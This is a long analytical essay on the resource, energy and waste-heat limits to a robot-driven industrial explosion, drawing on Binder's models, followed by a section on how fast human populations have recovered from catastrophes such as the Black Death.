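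Nickel is scarcer, and very little of it is in rich deposits. The best tenth of the ore contains only 1.7 per cent of the world's nickel, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for iron or zinc. Miners might eventually turn to nodules, which are metal-rich lumps on parts of the Pacific floor. Binder puts the nickel in one large area at 270 million tonnes, about twice the reserves on land. But the nodules are only about 1.3 per cent nickel, no better than many land deposits, and as of 2025 no company had mined them commercially.

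Dysprosium helps the strong magnets in electric motors work at high temperatures. It occurs with other rare earths, in proportions that miners cannot choose. To get enough dysprosium, an economy five or ten times today's size would have to mine and process 50 to 100 times the dysprosium's weight in other rare earths, most of which it might throw away. Motors without rare earths would avoid this, but they perform noticeably worse.

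Binder's reserve figures for iron, bauxite and lithium come from the US Geological Survey's (USGS) 2025 edition. The 2026 edition, which he uses in later work, differs only slightly. Nickel reserves rise from 130 million to 140 million tonnes, and iron reserves fall from 88 billion to 87 billion tonnes. USGS's *Lithium* (2026) reports large increases in lithium production capacity in eight countries during 2025, despite low prices. This fits Binder's view that permits limit lithium more than deposits do.

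The years of reserves in the table are misleading for a fast-growing industry, because they assume constant output. If output grows at rate g, reserves that would last R years at today's output last only

ln(1 + gR)/g

years. At 0.59 per year, the 76 years of iron reserves last 6.5 years, by which time miners would be digging up 46 times as much ore a year as now. The known resources of iron ore, including deposits that aren't yet worth mining, are about four times the reserves, but they would last only nine years. Miners would find more in the meantime, and higher prices would turn more resources into reserves. Still, even iron is abundant only compared with an economy a few times larger than today's.

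### How much poorer deposits would slow growth

*The AI Industrial Explosion* also calculates how the maximum growth rate changes when mines and wells need more capital. The baseline rate is 0.79 per year, which assumes that plants run round the clock and includes robots and computing but not construction lags. Each column multiplies the capital that mines and wells need per unit of output.

| Sector | 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
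|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Other minerals, such as sand and stone | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| All of these together | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Metals make little difference to the growth rate. Even if producing copper and similar metals required 20 times as much capital, the economy would still double in 11 months. Binder attributes this to mining being only about 1 per cent of output. He estimates that over the first few doublings, capital requirements would realistically rise two- to threefold for copper and similar metals and about 1.5-fold for iron, which would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year.

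Even the mineralogical barrier might not stop growth. If the capital needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc rose a hundredfold, the pattern in the table suggests that industry could grow by at most 0.63 per year. A thousandfold rise would reduce that maximum to 0.22 per year, a doubling time of at least three years. These figures are rough because they apply Skinner's range of 100 to 1,000, which is for energy, to capital.

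A commenter on the series objected that, by his own quick calculation, producing as much gold and silver as today from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy. He expected people to use less as prices rose, but noted that gold is fairly important in electronics. Binder's appendix has no separate estimate for either metal and groups them with iron in the table. Gold is probably a smaller problem than silver, since most of the gold ever mined is in jewellery, coins and bars, which electronics makers could buy and melt down. Most solar panels now use silver in their electrical contacts. The objection suggests that the average for a whole group of ores can hide a serious shortage of one metal, though it doesn't refute the growth rates for the first few doublings.

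### Oil, gas and coal

People have used 1,572 billion barrels of oil, about half of the world's recoverable total, and about 1,500 billion remain. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into building the roads, buildings and machines that now exist. He bases this on investment making up a quarter of the world's output and using 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the average. Those numbers put the share at 38 to 50 per cent, so a third is a fairly low estimate.

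An economy four times today's size would need three more capital stocks like the present one. Each would take 500 billion barrels of oil, so the three together would use all 1,500 billion barrels that remain, leaving none for lorries, ships or plastics in the meantime. When Binder includes these uses, each additional capital stock takes 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, so the remaining oil is enough for an economy only about 2.5 to 3 times today's size.

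Oil would also become more expensive well before it ran out. Wells on land in the Middle East break even at about $27 a barrel, American shale at $55 and Arctic oil at $90. Doubling the economy would use up most of the cheap sources and roughly double the capital needed per barrel.

The commenter who asked about gold pointed out that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and natural gas, though on a small scale. He also argued that some of the capital built with oil is no longer in service, and that making steel and electricity relies less on oil than on other fossil fuels. Binder replied that his limit applies only to today's production methods and that there are plenty of substitutes, such as hydrogen.

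Natural gas would last longer. The world has used only about 16 per cent of its recoverable gas, and Binder thinks shortages would begin once the economy reached 8 to 10 times its present size. Coal is more plentiful, with more than 10,000 billion tonnes recoverable compared with about 400 billion already used, although miners would have to go deeper for much of it. He expects climate effects to limit coal use long before scarcity does.

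### Growth without fossil fuels

To see how fast an economy could grow without fossil fuels, Binder replaces them with electricity in every sector's list of inputs. He substitutes one unit of electricity for every three units of fuel energy, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. This raises electricity demand by 42 per cent. He then models the whole power supply as coming from one technology at a time, using US government projections of each one's cost.

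The table gives his growth rates without construction lags. The figures with lags are rough estimates added here, calculated from g = k × e^(−gL) with a lag L of 0.29 years, which reproduces the fall from 0.70 to 0.59 in his main result.

| Power supply | Growth rate without lags | Growth rate with lags | Doubling time with lags (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.65 | 1.1 |
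| Fossil fuels, with 5 times the capital for oil and gas | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Nuclear, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.6 |
| Solar with 4 hours of batteries, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.7 |

Binder's main result of 0.59 per year is therefore too high for a fully electric economy at these costs. His allowance for scarcity lowers the rate by only 0.09, whereas replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries lowers it by 0.34. This is consistent with his later essay, which expects an economy without fossil fuels to double in closer to two years than one. The growth rate with nuclear power could be lower than the table suggests, because nuclear plants take much longer to build than an average factory.

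Batteries cause most of the slowdown in the solar case. Without storage, an economy could grow at 0.68 per year with 2030 solar panels and at 0.74 with the costs projected for 2035. With four hours of storage, those rates would fall to 0.45 and 0.49.

Several readers would consider four hours of battery storage far too short, and one told Binder so. A solar grid has to get through whole nights and cloudy weeks. Binder agreed that four hours is not enough and that batteries can be expensive. Four hours of storage add about 0.75 to 1/g, the number of years the economy would need to produce capital equal to its whole stock. If each further hour adds as much as each of the first four, 12 hours of storage would lower the growth rate to about 0.27 per year and lengthen the doubling time to 2.6 years.

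A real grid would probably do better than that by mixing solar with wind, nuclear and some gas. Factories that need little capital could also shut down at night, although idle machines slow growth. A doubling time of about two years is a reasonable estimate for an economy that gives up fossil fuels and uses technology expected around 2030. Cheaper storage would shorten this time more than cheaper panels.

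### Sunlight, land and scarce elements

*Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), an 80,000 Hours interview, gives a very high estimate of how much energy industry could eventually use on Earth. Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, puts the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and present energy use at around 10¹³ watts. Collecting 5 to 10 per cent of that sunlight would give each person more than a million watts, enough to run 10,000 robots if each used no more energy than a human body.

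Land sets a tighter limit. In a sunny place, the ground receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Binder assumes panels that convert 25 per cent of it, with a fifth of that lost to dust, heat and other causes, which leaves 40 watts. Panels covering all the land on Earth would deliver about 6,000 terawatts (a terawatt is 10¹² watts). The world now uses about 18 terawatts, so there is room for just over eight doublings, but that would leave no land for fields, forests or cities. Covering a tenth of the land would allow five doublings. Industry could also put panels on the sea or get more work from each unit of electricity, and either would add a doubling or two.

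Some elements might run out sooner. Binder calculated the materials needed for a thin plastic solar panel designed to be produced very quickly. Its light-absorbing layers are made of perovskite, a type of crystal that in his design contains caesium and iodine. Known reserves of caesium would run out at about 60 terawatts and those of iodine at about 70, both less than two doublings from today's energy use. Tin reserves would run out below 500 terawatts. Copper reserves would last until about 1,100 terawatts if nobody used copper for anything else.

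These figures reflect the limits of one panel design more than those of solar power in general. Seawater contains far more iodine than any panels would need, though extracting it would cost more. Binder thinks engineers could do without caesium, and silicon panels need neither element. He also expects his assumption of fixed technology to fail long before minerals run short, because after a few doublings AI systems doing research would vastly outnumber human researchers. He is probably right if full automation arrives at all, but such changes in technology would also make any estimate for an economy hundreds of times today's size very uncertain.

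### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, whether it runs a motor, a furnace or a computer. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman treats the Earth's ability to radiate this heat into space as the hardest physical limit to engineer around.

Waste heat alone would warm the planet by 1 °C if energy use grew to about 108 times today's level, or by 6.8 doublings. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre of its surface and radiates the same amount back into space. If it became 1 °C warmer and nothing else changed, it would radiate about 3.8 watts per square metre more, so waste heat would have to reach that level to cause the warming. Over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square metres, that is about 1,900 terawatts. The world now uses 18 terawatts, or 0.035 watts per square metre.

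The real limit is probably lower, because warming causes further warming as ice melts and the air holds more water vapour. Climate scientists expect about 3 °C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps roughly 4 watts per square metre. At that ratio, 1.3 watts per square metre of waste heat would cause 1 °C of warming, and energy use would reach that level after 5.2 doublings.

If energy use doubled every 1.2 years, waste heat from industry would cause 1 °C of warming in six to eight years. At the electric economy's 1.7 years per doubling, it would take nine to twelve. Three or four more doublings would bring the warming to around 10 °C. The oceans would delay some of this warming by decades because they warm slowly.

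The calculation fits nuclear power and fossil fuels best, because all their heat is additional. A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so each watt of electricity it supplies adds about three watts of heat to the planet. Solar panels use energy that has already reached the Earth, so they add heat only where they absorb more sunlight than the surface they cover. They would add almost none on a dark sea. If a desert receives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects 35 per cent of it, a panel that reflects 10 per cent would absorb an extra 50 watts per square metre to deliver 40 watts of electricity.

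Shulman's figure of 5 to 10 per cent of sunlight is plausible only if most of the energy comes from sunlight that the Earth would absorb anyway. If reactors released 10¹⁶ watts of heat, the lower end of his range, they would add about 20 watts per square metre and warm the planet by 5 °C, even without further effects such as melting ice. With those effects, the warming could be around 15 °C.

Machines could keep working at temperatures that would kill people and most animals, so waste heat is a firm limit only if whoever controls the industry wants to keep the planet habitable. Shulman expects the heat eventually to push industry off the planet, starting with computing, because there is little reason to keep computer chips on Earth. He estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to get rid of heat as Earth does, which would allow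 industry to double about 31 more times.

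## How short a doubling could become

Binder's doubling time of 1.2 years assumes that robots would run American factories the way people ran them in 2017. Binder expects considerably faster growth once companies redesign production for robots. The evidence for faster growth gets weaker the further production departs from today's methods. Methods that companies already use, or once used, might shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. Engineers might be able to build a solar power system that doubles in about two weeks, though nobody has tried. Claims that industry could double within days rely on comparisons with insects and bacteria.

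### Factories without offices

Companies spend a lot on things that only their human workers need, such as offices, payroll systems and the cabs of lorries. In a later part of his series, Binder removes these from his model by cutting offices and shops entirely and reducing the cost of vehicles and factory buildings by a tenth. This raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 per year and shortens the doubling time from 12 months to nine and a half. Binder is rightly more confident about this change than about any other, because robots don't need offices, but he has to guess how much accounting and legal work an automated company would still need.

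These rates include a separate delay for each industry, but the delays are optimistically short. Binder assumes that nobody waits for a permit and that robots build as fast as the fastest builders do now. The rates also leave out the extra capital needed for poorer ores, which is one reason they start from 0.68 rather than his main result of 0.59.

A fast-growing economy would also do better with cheap equipment that wears out quickly. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold during the 30-year life of a machine. Nearly all of the machine's output then comes when the economy is so large that one machine hardly matters, so it would be better to build more machines now, even if they are flimsier. Binder calculates that this change alone could raise the growth rate from 0.68 to just under 0.85. But the calculationirelies on guesses by Claude, an AI model, about how much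 builders could save on each kind of equipment, and no measurements support those guesses. Some savings are clearly impossible, since a foundation has to carry the same load however long the factory stands.

Better management would help less. The top tenth of plants in a typical manufacturing industry produce roughly 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap. Part of the gain would come from using less labour, which would already be cheap.

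Cheap labour would also let companies use more workers and less equipment. In Binder's model, robots and computing replace a worker for about 8 per cent of the present wage, and half of all industries then more than halve their equipment per unit of output. Economists have measured this response only for small changes in wages. Binder applies their results to a fall of more than 90 per cent, and warns against taking the numbers too seriously.

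Older production methods provide some better evidence. For seventy years, American companies have replaced workers with machinery, so each worker makes more but each unit of output takes more capital. With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017. A steel mill that needs fifty workers and little machinery is a poor investment today but would be a good one for an owner with plenty of robots.

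Binder therefore lets his model choose among the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. It can't pick only the best parts of each year, so an aluminium smelter from 1972 also has to use the builders and lawyers of 1972. Only 97 of the 398 sectors make goods similar enough to compare across the years. The comparison is most reliable for goods that statisticians count in tonnes or kilowatt-hours. For others, such as machinery, Binder has to compare sales adjusted for inflation, which is a much weaker guide to whether two machines do the same job.

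| Production methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.68 | 12.2 |
| 2017 methods without offices and other provisions for workers | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| The same, with older methods for goods counted in physical units | 1.12 | 7.4 |
| 2017 methods without offices, with cheaper equipment, better management and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 5.9 to 6.5 |
| Older methods for all comparable goods, without offices and with cheaper equipment and better management | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 4.9 |

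Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The slower end has reasonable support because it needs little more than empty offices and methods that factories have used on a large scale. A doubling time of four or five months depends on Claude's guesses about equipment and on doubtful comparisons between old and new machinery.

Wood supplies are another weakness. Binder assumes that sawmills can use existing forests and allows 90 days to fell and process the trees. Allowing a year instead changes the growth rates with older methods by 0.15 to 0.45 per year. Trees take much longer than a year to grow, so an economy that doubled every few months would soon have to build with something else.

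Fossil fuels matter even more. With offices removed and no delays, Binder's model economy can grow at 1.15 per year. If it runs on ordinary solar panels instead of fossil fuels, the rate drops to 0.48, a doubling time of 17 months. Cheaper equipment and older methods might recover some of the lost growth, but Binder gives no combined figure. The estimate of a four-to-eight-month doubling time therefore applies to an economy that still burns oil, gas and coal. To grow that fast without them, it would need a quicker way to build solar power.

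### Energy payback time

The energy payback time is the time a power source needs to deliver as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Suppose that all the energy from a field of such panels goes into making more panels. Each day, the field then produces enough energy to enlarge itself by a tenth, so its growth rate is

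g = 1/T

where T is the payback time. With T at ten days, g is 0.1 per day and the field doubles in 0.693 × 10, or about seven days. An economy that runs on these panels can't keep growing faster than this, because everything it makes takes energy. It will in fact grow more slowly, since it also needs energy for other things.

Binder finds that today's solar power has a payback time of about 1.6 years when he includes all suppliers, which limits growth to 0.64 per year. A commenter on Forethought's note on the industrial explosion saw payback time as a serious obstacle to fast doubling. Another replied that nothing in physics requires a solar panel to take a year to generate the energy used to make it, and that it could take a day or two.

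Binder's design for a faster system supports the second commenter. A normal solar panel is heavy because it has to survive outdoors for about 25 years, but Binder designs everything to last one year. His panel is a plastic film, much like the sheeting farmers lay over fields, which robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. Two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, absorb the light. A square metre weighs 100 grams, takes about 4 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts in a sunny place. At that rate, it generates as much energy as was used to make it in about 28 hours.

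Binder adds batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, which brings the payback time to 10.4 days. The panels account for 1.8 days of this, the batteries for 2.0, and the cables, converters and transmission line for 6.6. With a 3,000-kilometre line, the total would be 28 days. Batteries save energy over long distances because without them the line would have to carry the full midday current and would need about two and a half times as much metal.

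More efficient smelters wouldn't shorten these times by much, because the best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy the chemistry requires. If every material took only that minimum, the payback time would still be 3.4 days. Most of the improvement on today's panels comes from using less material.

### Counting the factories

The 10.4-day figure leaves out the energy needed to build the smelters and factories that make the system. This hardly matters in a slow-growing economy, where the energy used to build a smelter is spread over decades of output. It matters more in a fast-growing economy, because most smelters are new and have made little so far.

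Binder measures this effect by how long each plant must run before the energy that has gone into its products equals the energy that went into building it. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 2,600 gigajoules to build, and the aluminium it makes in a year takes about 62,000. It therefore reaches that point after about 16 days. Smelting aluminium accounts for about 3 days of the system's payback time. If the economy grows at rate g per day, the average cell is 1/g days old, and building the cells adds another 3 × 16 × g days. Adding up all 36 production processes gives a total payback time of

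T = 10.4 + 154g

days. Since g can be at most 1/T, the fastest possible growth satisfies

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

which gives a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Binder then adds the time it takes to process materials and build the factories, which lengthens the doubling time to 16 days. Even if every material waited 12 days at each step of the supply chain, it would still be about a month at most. Factories as capital-hungry as today's would lengthen the 13 days to 32.

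Binder's estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three without affecting his conclusion that solar power could double in weeks. Claude helped with the design and estimated the size and building time of most of the factories. Some of the parts don't exist yet. No company makes this kind of perovskite panel on a large scale, and the batteries need a catalyst that researchers have tested for only a few hundred hours. The batteries cover a normal night, but a run of cloudy days would leave the system short of power.

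Even after growth stopped, the owners of such a system would also have to replace all of its film every year. Supplying the world's present energy use would take about 450,000 square kilometres of film, roughly the area of Sweden, even without losses. Replacing it would use only about 3 per cent of the energy the film delivered, but it would create a lot of plastic waste.

### Why the whole economy might be slower

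Even if the power system could double in two weeks, the rest of industry might take longer. Binder's limit applies only to energy, and he says robots, vehicles and chips could be slower because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much.

Binder's figures for today's economy show that the growth limit calculated from one sector can be far above the limit for the whole economy. Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time of any sector, about 40 days, which alone would allow growth of 9 per year. The whole economy can grow at only 1.15 per year, because each sector also has to supply all the others. Even if energy were free, growth would rise to only 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months. To double in weeks, industry would have to redesign its machine works and chip plants as thoroughly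 as Binder redesigns its power supply.

Chips look especially difficult. Binder estimates that a plant making the simple silicon switches in his solar power system would have to run for 151 days to match the energy used to build it, compared with 16 days for the aluminium cell. A wafer of advanced chips now spends about 90 days in production. An economy that doubled every 16 days would grow almost fiftyfold in that time, so chip plants would have to start about fifty wafers for every one they finished. Binder expects AI to cut production times to a third, but he has not worked out a design for a chip plant as he has for solar power. The two-week figure shows that energy need not prevent such growth, but not whether the rest of industry could grow that fast.

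### Flies, duckweed and very small machines

Living things already copy themselves much faster than any factory could. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that fruit flies can double in about a day if all their eggs survive, since a female can lay 100 eggs a day and the eggs become adults in a week. Rats need about six weeks. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse give doubling times of less than a week for fruit flies, less than 48 hours for duckweed (a small floating plant), and less than ten minutes for the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*.

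These examples show that complicated objects can copy themselves quickly, but none of these organisms does everything a self-replicating industry would have to do. Fruit flies in a laboratory live on food that someone else has made, much as von Neumann's machine relies on a sea of spare parts. Duckweed is a better comparison because it makes its own tissue from sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals, but it can't smelt iron, build a bridge or send power to a factory 1,000 kilometres away. People also can't tell a fly what to build. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a computer chip will run any program, whereas no such code exists for a fly's brain.

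They take days or weeks as an upper limit on how fast robots could double. A commenter objected that evolution is unlikely to have found the fastest possible design, so engineers might do better. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that evolution can't favor a short-term loss that would speed up copying later, whereas investors accept such losses. This is a good reason not to treat the fruit fly as a limit, but it doesn't establish whether a machine that makes steel and chips could match the fly.

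Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones partly because of geometry, and the same is true of machines. If material moves through a machine at a fixed speed, the amount the machine can process each second depends on the area of its opening, which is proportional to the square of its length. Its mass is proportional to the cube of its length. A machine one-fifth as long therefore processes 1/25 as much material per second but weighs 1/125 as much, so it processes its own weight in material five times faster.

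An engineer commenting on Binder's series used this rule to argue that industry should shrink. He started with a machine shop that could copy itself in about a year with human staff. Running it day and night, using shorter-lived equipment and making everything five times smaller cut the doubling time to about five weeks. The tiny industry could grow first and build full-sized goods later. He acknowledged that ovens and electric motors do not follow the rule. Small ovens lose heat faster because they have more surface for their volume. Shrinking a chip plant would not help much either, since the patterns it prints are already close to the smallest that engineers can make. His calculation is rough, but it accounts for shrinking the equipment, which none of Binder's models do.

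Forethought's note predicts that this shrinking will end in nanotechnology, with machines about as small as Drexler's assemblers. Even if people could control such machines, the machines would still need energy. If they stored power overnight and sent it across a country, they would need batteries and cables like those in Binder's solar design, and Binder thinks their doubling time would also be measured in weeks. Machines that used all their power when and where they collected it could do without the batteries and cables. The thickness of their solar collectors would then set the limit, and Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days. His estimate considers only energy, and nobody has a design for the machines.

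### Learning by making more

Industry might also speed up simply by growing, because companies usually get better at making things the more they make. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in cost each time the total number ever made doubles. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the fall at about 20 per cent for solar panels, which halves the cost after roughly three doublings. They also report that panel prices fell more than 200-fold while capacity grew more than 100,000-fold, which implies about 27 per cent per doubling. If humanoid robots followed the 20 per cent curve, a 100,000-fold increase in the total made would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $2,500.

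Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve costs. The estimates are 1 to 10 for chemicals, 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy and 3 for the whole economy. They argue that if robots and other equipment take half as much to make, the same industry can make twice as many, so its growth rate doubles. They expect this to happen after every one to five doublings of the number of robots.

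If the growth rate doubles after every n doublings of industry, each doubling takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before. The table shows an industry whose first doubling takes a year. Without learning, its first ten doublings would take ten years.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time for the first ten doublings | Length of the eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 9 hours |
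| 3 | 4.4 years | 5 weeks |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 3 months |

If learning continued forever, the industry would become infinitely large within two to eight years, so the curve must flatten at some point. Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate from fewer than 100,000 humanoids to the 100 trillion that 5 per cent of the Earth's sunlight could power. By then, the doubling time would be a few days on their cautious assumption, a few hours on their middle one and less than a second on their most aggressive one. The last result is absurd, which is a good reason to distrust the method when extrapolating that far.

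The data on robots are also poor. The only learning curve Davidson and Hadshar found for them comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish the underlying numbers. It has costs halving with every doubling. Davidson and Hadshar's figure of 3 for the whole economy counts doublings of research spending, not of output. They assume the two would grow together, which is reasonable but untested. One commenter thought very capable AI would need fewer doublings than people do, because it would learn more from each robot it built.

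A deeper problem with applying past learning curves to a machine economy is that they measure cost in money, and companies have often cut costs by replacing workers with machinery. Binder's historical comparison suggests that American industry became less able to copy itself between 1947 and 2017, even as it became far more productive per worker. A machine economy would have strong reason to learn how to save capital instead. It might learn this just as quickly, but the usual learning curves can't show whether it would.

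Davidson and Hadshar also warn that factories or power stations could hold back growth if their learning curves are less favourable than robots'. Humanoids could double about 30 times before reaching 100 trillion because there are so few of them now. Energy supply starts from a much larger base and could double only about eight times, even if solar panels covered all the land on Earth. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of energy supply, a doubling time of one year would fall to about two months by the end, or to about four months if it took five.

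## How fast human populations recover from great losses

Nobody can shorten human childhood, so a human population takes decades to double even if almost every child survives. This limits how fast the survivors of a catastrophe could restore their numbers, and most populations in history have grown far more slowly than this limit. Production can recover faster than population. It may take only a decade if skilled workers and institutions survive, but it could take centuries or longer if they don't.

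### The upper limit on population growth

A population grows if women have, on average, more than one daughter who lives to have children herself. The growth rate is approximately

g = ln(b × f × s)/T

where b is the average number of births per woman, f is the share of babies who are girls (about 0.49), s is the share of girls who survive to have children, and T is the average age of mothers when they give birth.

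A woman who has her first child at 20 and another every two and a half years has nine children by the age of 40. Her average age at their births is 30. If one woman in ten has no children and the rest have nine, b is 8.1. If 85 per cent of girls survive, women have an average of 8.1 × 0.49 × 0.85, or 3.4, surviving daughters. The growth rate is then ln(3.4)/30, or about 0.041 per year. The table shows the rate under other assumptions.

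| Births and survival | Growth rate (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| First birth at 20, every girl survives | 4.6 | 15 |
| First birth at 20, 85% survive | 4.1 | 17 |
| First birth at 20, 60% survive | 2.9 | 24 |
| First birth at 20, 50% survive | 2.3 | 30 |
| First birth at 25, 85% survive | 3.0 | 23 |
| 2.3 births per woman, 97% survive | 0.3 | 230 |

Even if no child died, growth would stay below 5 per cent a year, because each generation takes about 30 years. Starting families five years later slows growth about as much as losing an extra quarter of all girls. A reasonable upper limit on growth is 3 to 4 per cent a year for a healthy population in which women marry young and nobody uses birth control.

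The last row is closest to the world today. A summary of the United Nations' 2024 projections by IISD, a research institute, puts the worldwide average at 2.3 births per woman, with more than half of all countries below 2.1. If women who survived a collapse still averaged 2.3 births, the population would shrink if more than about 11 per cent of girls died young.

### The fastest-growing populations

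The Hutterites, a religious community who share property and live in farm colonies in Canada and the northern United States, have come very close to the limit. About 440 of them began living communally in South Dakota in the 1870s, and by 1990 there were about 31,500. Their population grew 3.7 per cent a year for more than a century, with very few converts. They opposed birth control, and according to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, married women born up to the early 1900s had about ten children on average. Demographers use them as a standard partly because Hutterite preachers kept and checked detailed family records.

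Around 1950, Time magazine reported 45.9 Hutterite births a year for every 1,000 people, compared with 24.1 in the United States as a whole. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a fifth of a young, fast-growing population, so they had a baby every four or five years on average, an average that includes women who were unmarried or nearly past childbearing. If nobody died, that birth rate would make the population grow by 4.6 per cent a year. With 5 to 10 deaths per 1,000 people, it would grow by 3.6 to 4.1 per cent, which fits the limit calculated from family size.

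Survivors of a collapse would probably grow more slowly than the Hutterites, who had modern medicine and could buy from the surrounding economy whatever they couldn't make. Hutterite growth has also slowed. They began to marry later, and births fell from more than ten per woman to 4.8 by 1990, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*. The census found 58,392 Hutterites in North America in 2024, which implies growth of only 1.8 per cent a year since 1990. Steven Nolt, who directs the centre that carried out the census, suggests that colony housing leaves little room for large families.

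He also says that Amish and Old Order Mennonite groups have grown by 3.5 per cent a year, doubling about every 20 years. *Amish fertility in the United States* estimates the marital fertility rate, which is roughly the number of children a woman would have if she were married throughout her childbearing years. The rate for the US population is 4.1, while estimates for the Amish range from 7.1 to 11.2, depending on the records and on how researchers identify Amish households.

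According to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023), the world's population grew fastest in 1963, at 2.3 per cent a year, when better health had reduced deaths but many families were still large. At that rate, a population doubles in about 30 years. Before 1700, growth averaged 0.04 per cent a year, a doubling time of more than 1,700 years. Growth is now 0.9 per cent a year, and the UN expects the population to be shrinking slowly by the end of the century.

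### The Black Death and other great losses

England took almost three centuries to recover from the Black Death, the plague epidemic that arrived in 1348. *English Medieval Population* (Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen, 2011) uses manor and tax records to estimate that the population fell from 4.81 million in 1348 to 2.60 million in 1351, a loss of 46 per cent. By 1450 it had fallen further, to 1.90 million, and in 1541 it was still 2.83 million. England had about 5.3 million people in 1650, so it probably regained its 1348 population around 1630. If the survivors had grown in number by 3.5 per cent a year from 1351, they could have regained it in 18 years.

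The estimated recovery time depends on how many people escaped the poll tax of 1377 and how many were children too young to pay it. Broadberry and colleagues estimate England's population that year at 2.50 million, but earlier historians' assumptions give figures from 2.23 to 3.22 million. The highest figure would imply a population of about 6.2 million before the plague, which England did not reach again until the eighteenth century. Broadberry and colleagues doubt that English farms could have fed so many.

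England recovered much faster from a smaller loss earlier in the century. The Great Famine and its aftermath reduced the population by 12 per cent between 1315 and 1325, but growth of about 0.7 per cent a year made it larger than before by 1348. At that rate, England could have recovered from the Black Death by the 1440s, had the plague not returned in 1361, 1369 and 1375. The later outbreaks may have killed a disproportionate number of young people, who would otherwise have become parents.

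Poverty probably did not hold the population back, since real wages rose sharply after the plague and began to fall only around 1450. Mayhew and Ball, who compare England with France, Flanders and Scotland, think the economy still played a part. Countries that reduced the precious metal in their coins more than England did had rising prices and earlier population growth. Mayhew and Ball doubt that plague was deadlier in England, and suggest that a recession may have reduced marriages and births. Europe as a whole also recovered slowly, with about 73 million people in 1310 and 51 million in 1450.

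The indigenous peoples of the Americas suffered a catastrophic loss after 1492, but its size is harder to establish. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) note in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* that the loss took place over centuries. New diseases, conquest and forced labour followed one another, so recovery had no single starting point. Because later growth came partly from settlers, enslaved Africans and their descendants, the recovery time depends on who is counted.

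Riris and colleagues' study covers 154 population declines in 16 regions over 30,000 years. Most of this period has no censuses, so they use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as an index of how many people lived in a region. The median decline lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500 years. In about a third of the declines, the index fell by more than half.

A full recovery usually took longer than 98 years, and often another decline came first. In this study, a decline is a period when the index is well below its expected trend. At the end of 86 per cent of declines, the index was still lower than at the start, and in only about 40 per cent had it reached 90 per cent or more of its earlier level.

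Regions with more frequent declines lost fewer people each time and recovered better. Riris and colleagues suggest that repeated declines made societies more adaptable, but they found a correlation and did not establish its cause. Industrial societies have had few comparable losses to learn from, so the result is mildly discouraging for them, if it applies to them at all.

### Why most populations grow slowly

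Archaeological averages can hide short periods of fast growth. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) compares growth rates from radiocarbon dates, which are at most about 0.3 per cent a year, with rates from censuses of more recent hunter-gatherers. Most census rates are between 1.4 and 2 per cent a year, and old tax records for the Sámi of northern Scandinavia imply 1 to 3 per cent during periods of growth.

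To learn why the rates differ, Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years, and generated the radiocarbon dates it would have left behind. The dates showed the long-term average but not the booms and crashes. Populations in Riris and colleagues' study may therefore have recovered from individual disasters much faster than the index suggests.

But fast growth never lasted. A hundred people whose numbers grew by 1 per cent a year would have billions of descendants in less than 2,000 years. Wars caused the Sámi population to crash in the late sixteenth century. It crashed again between 1645 and 1655, after a period of rapid growth, and people complained of hunger and a lack of game. They had probably hunted more than the land could replace.

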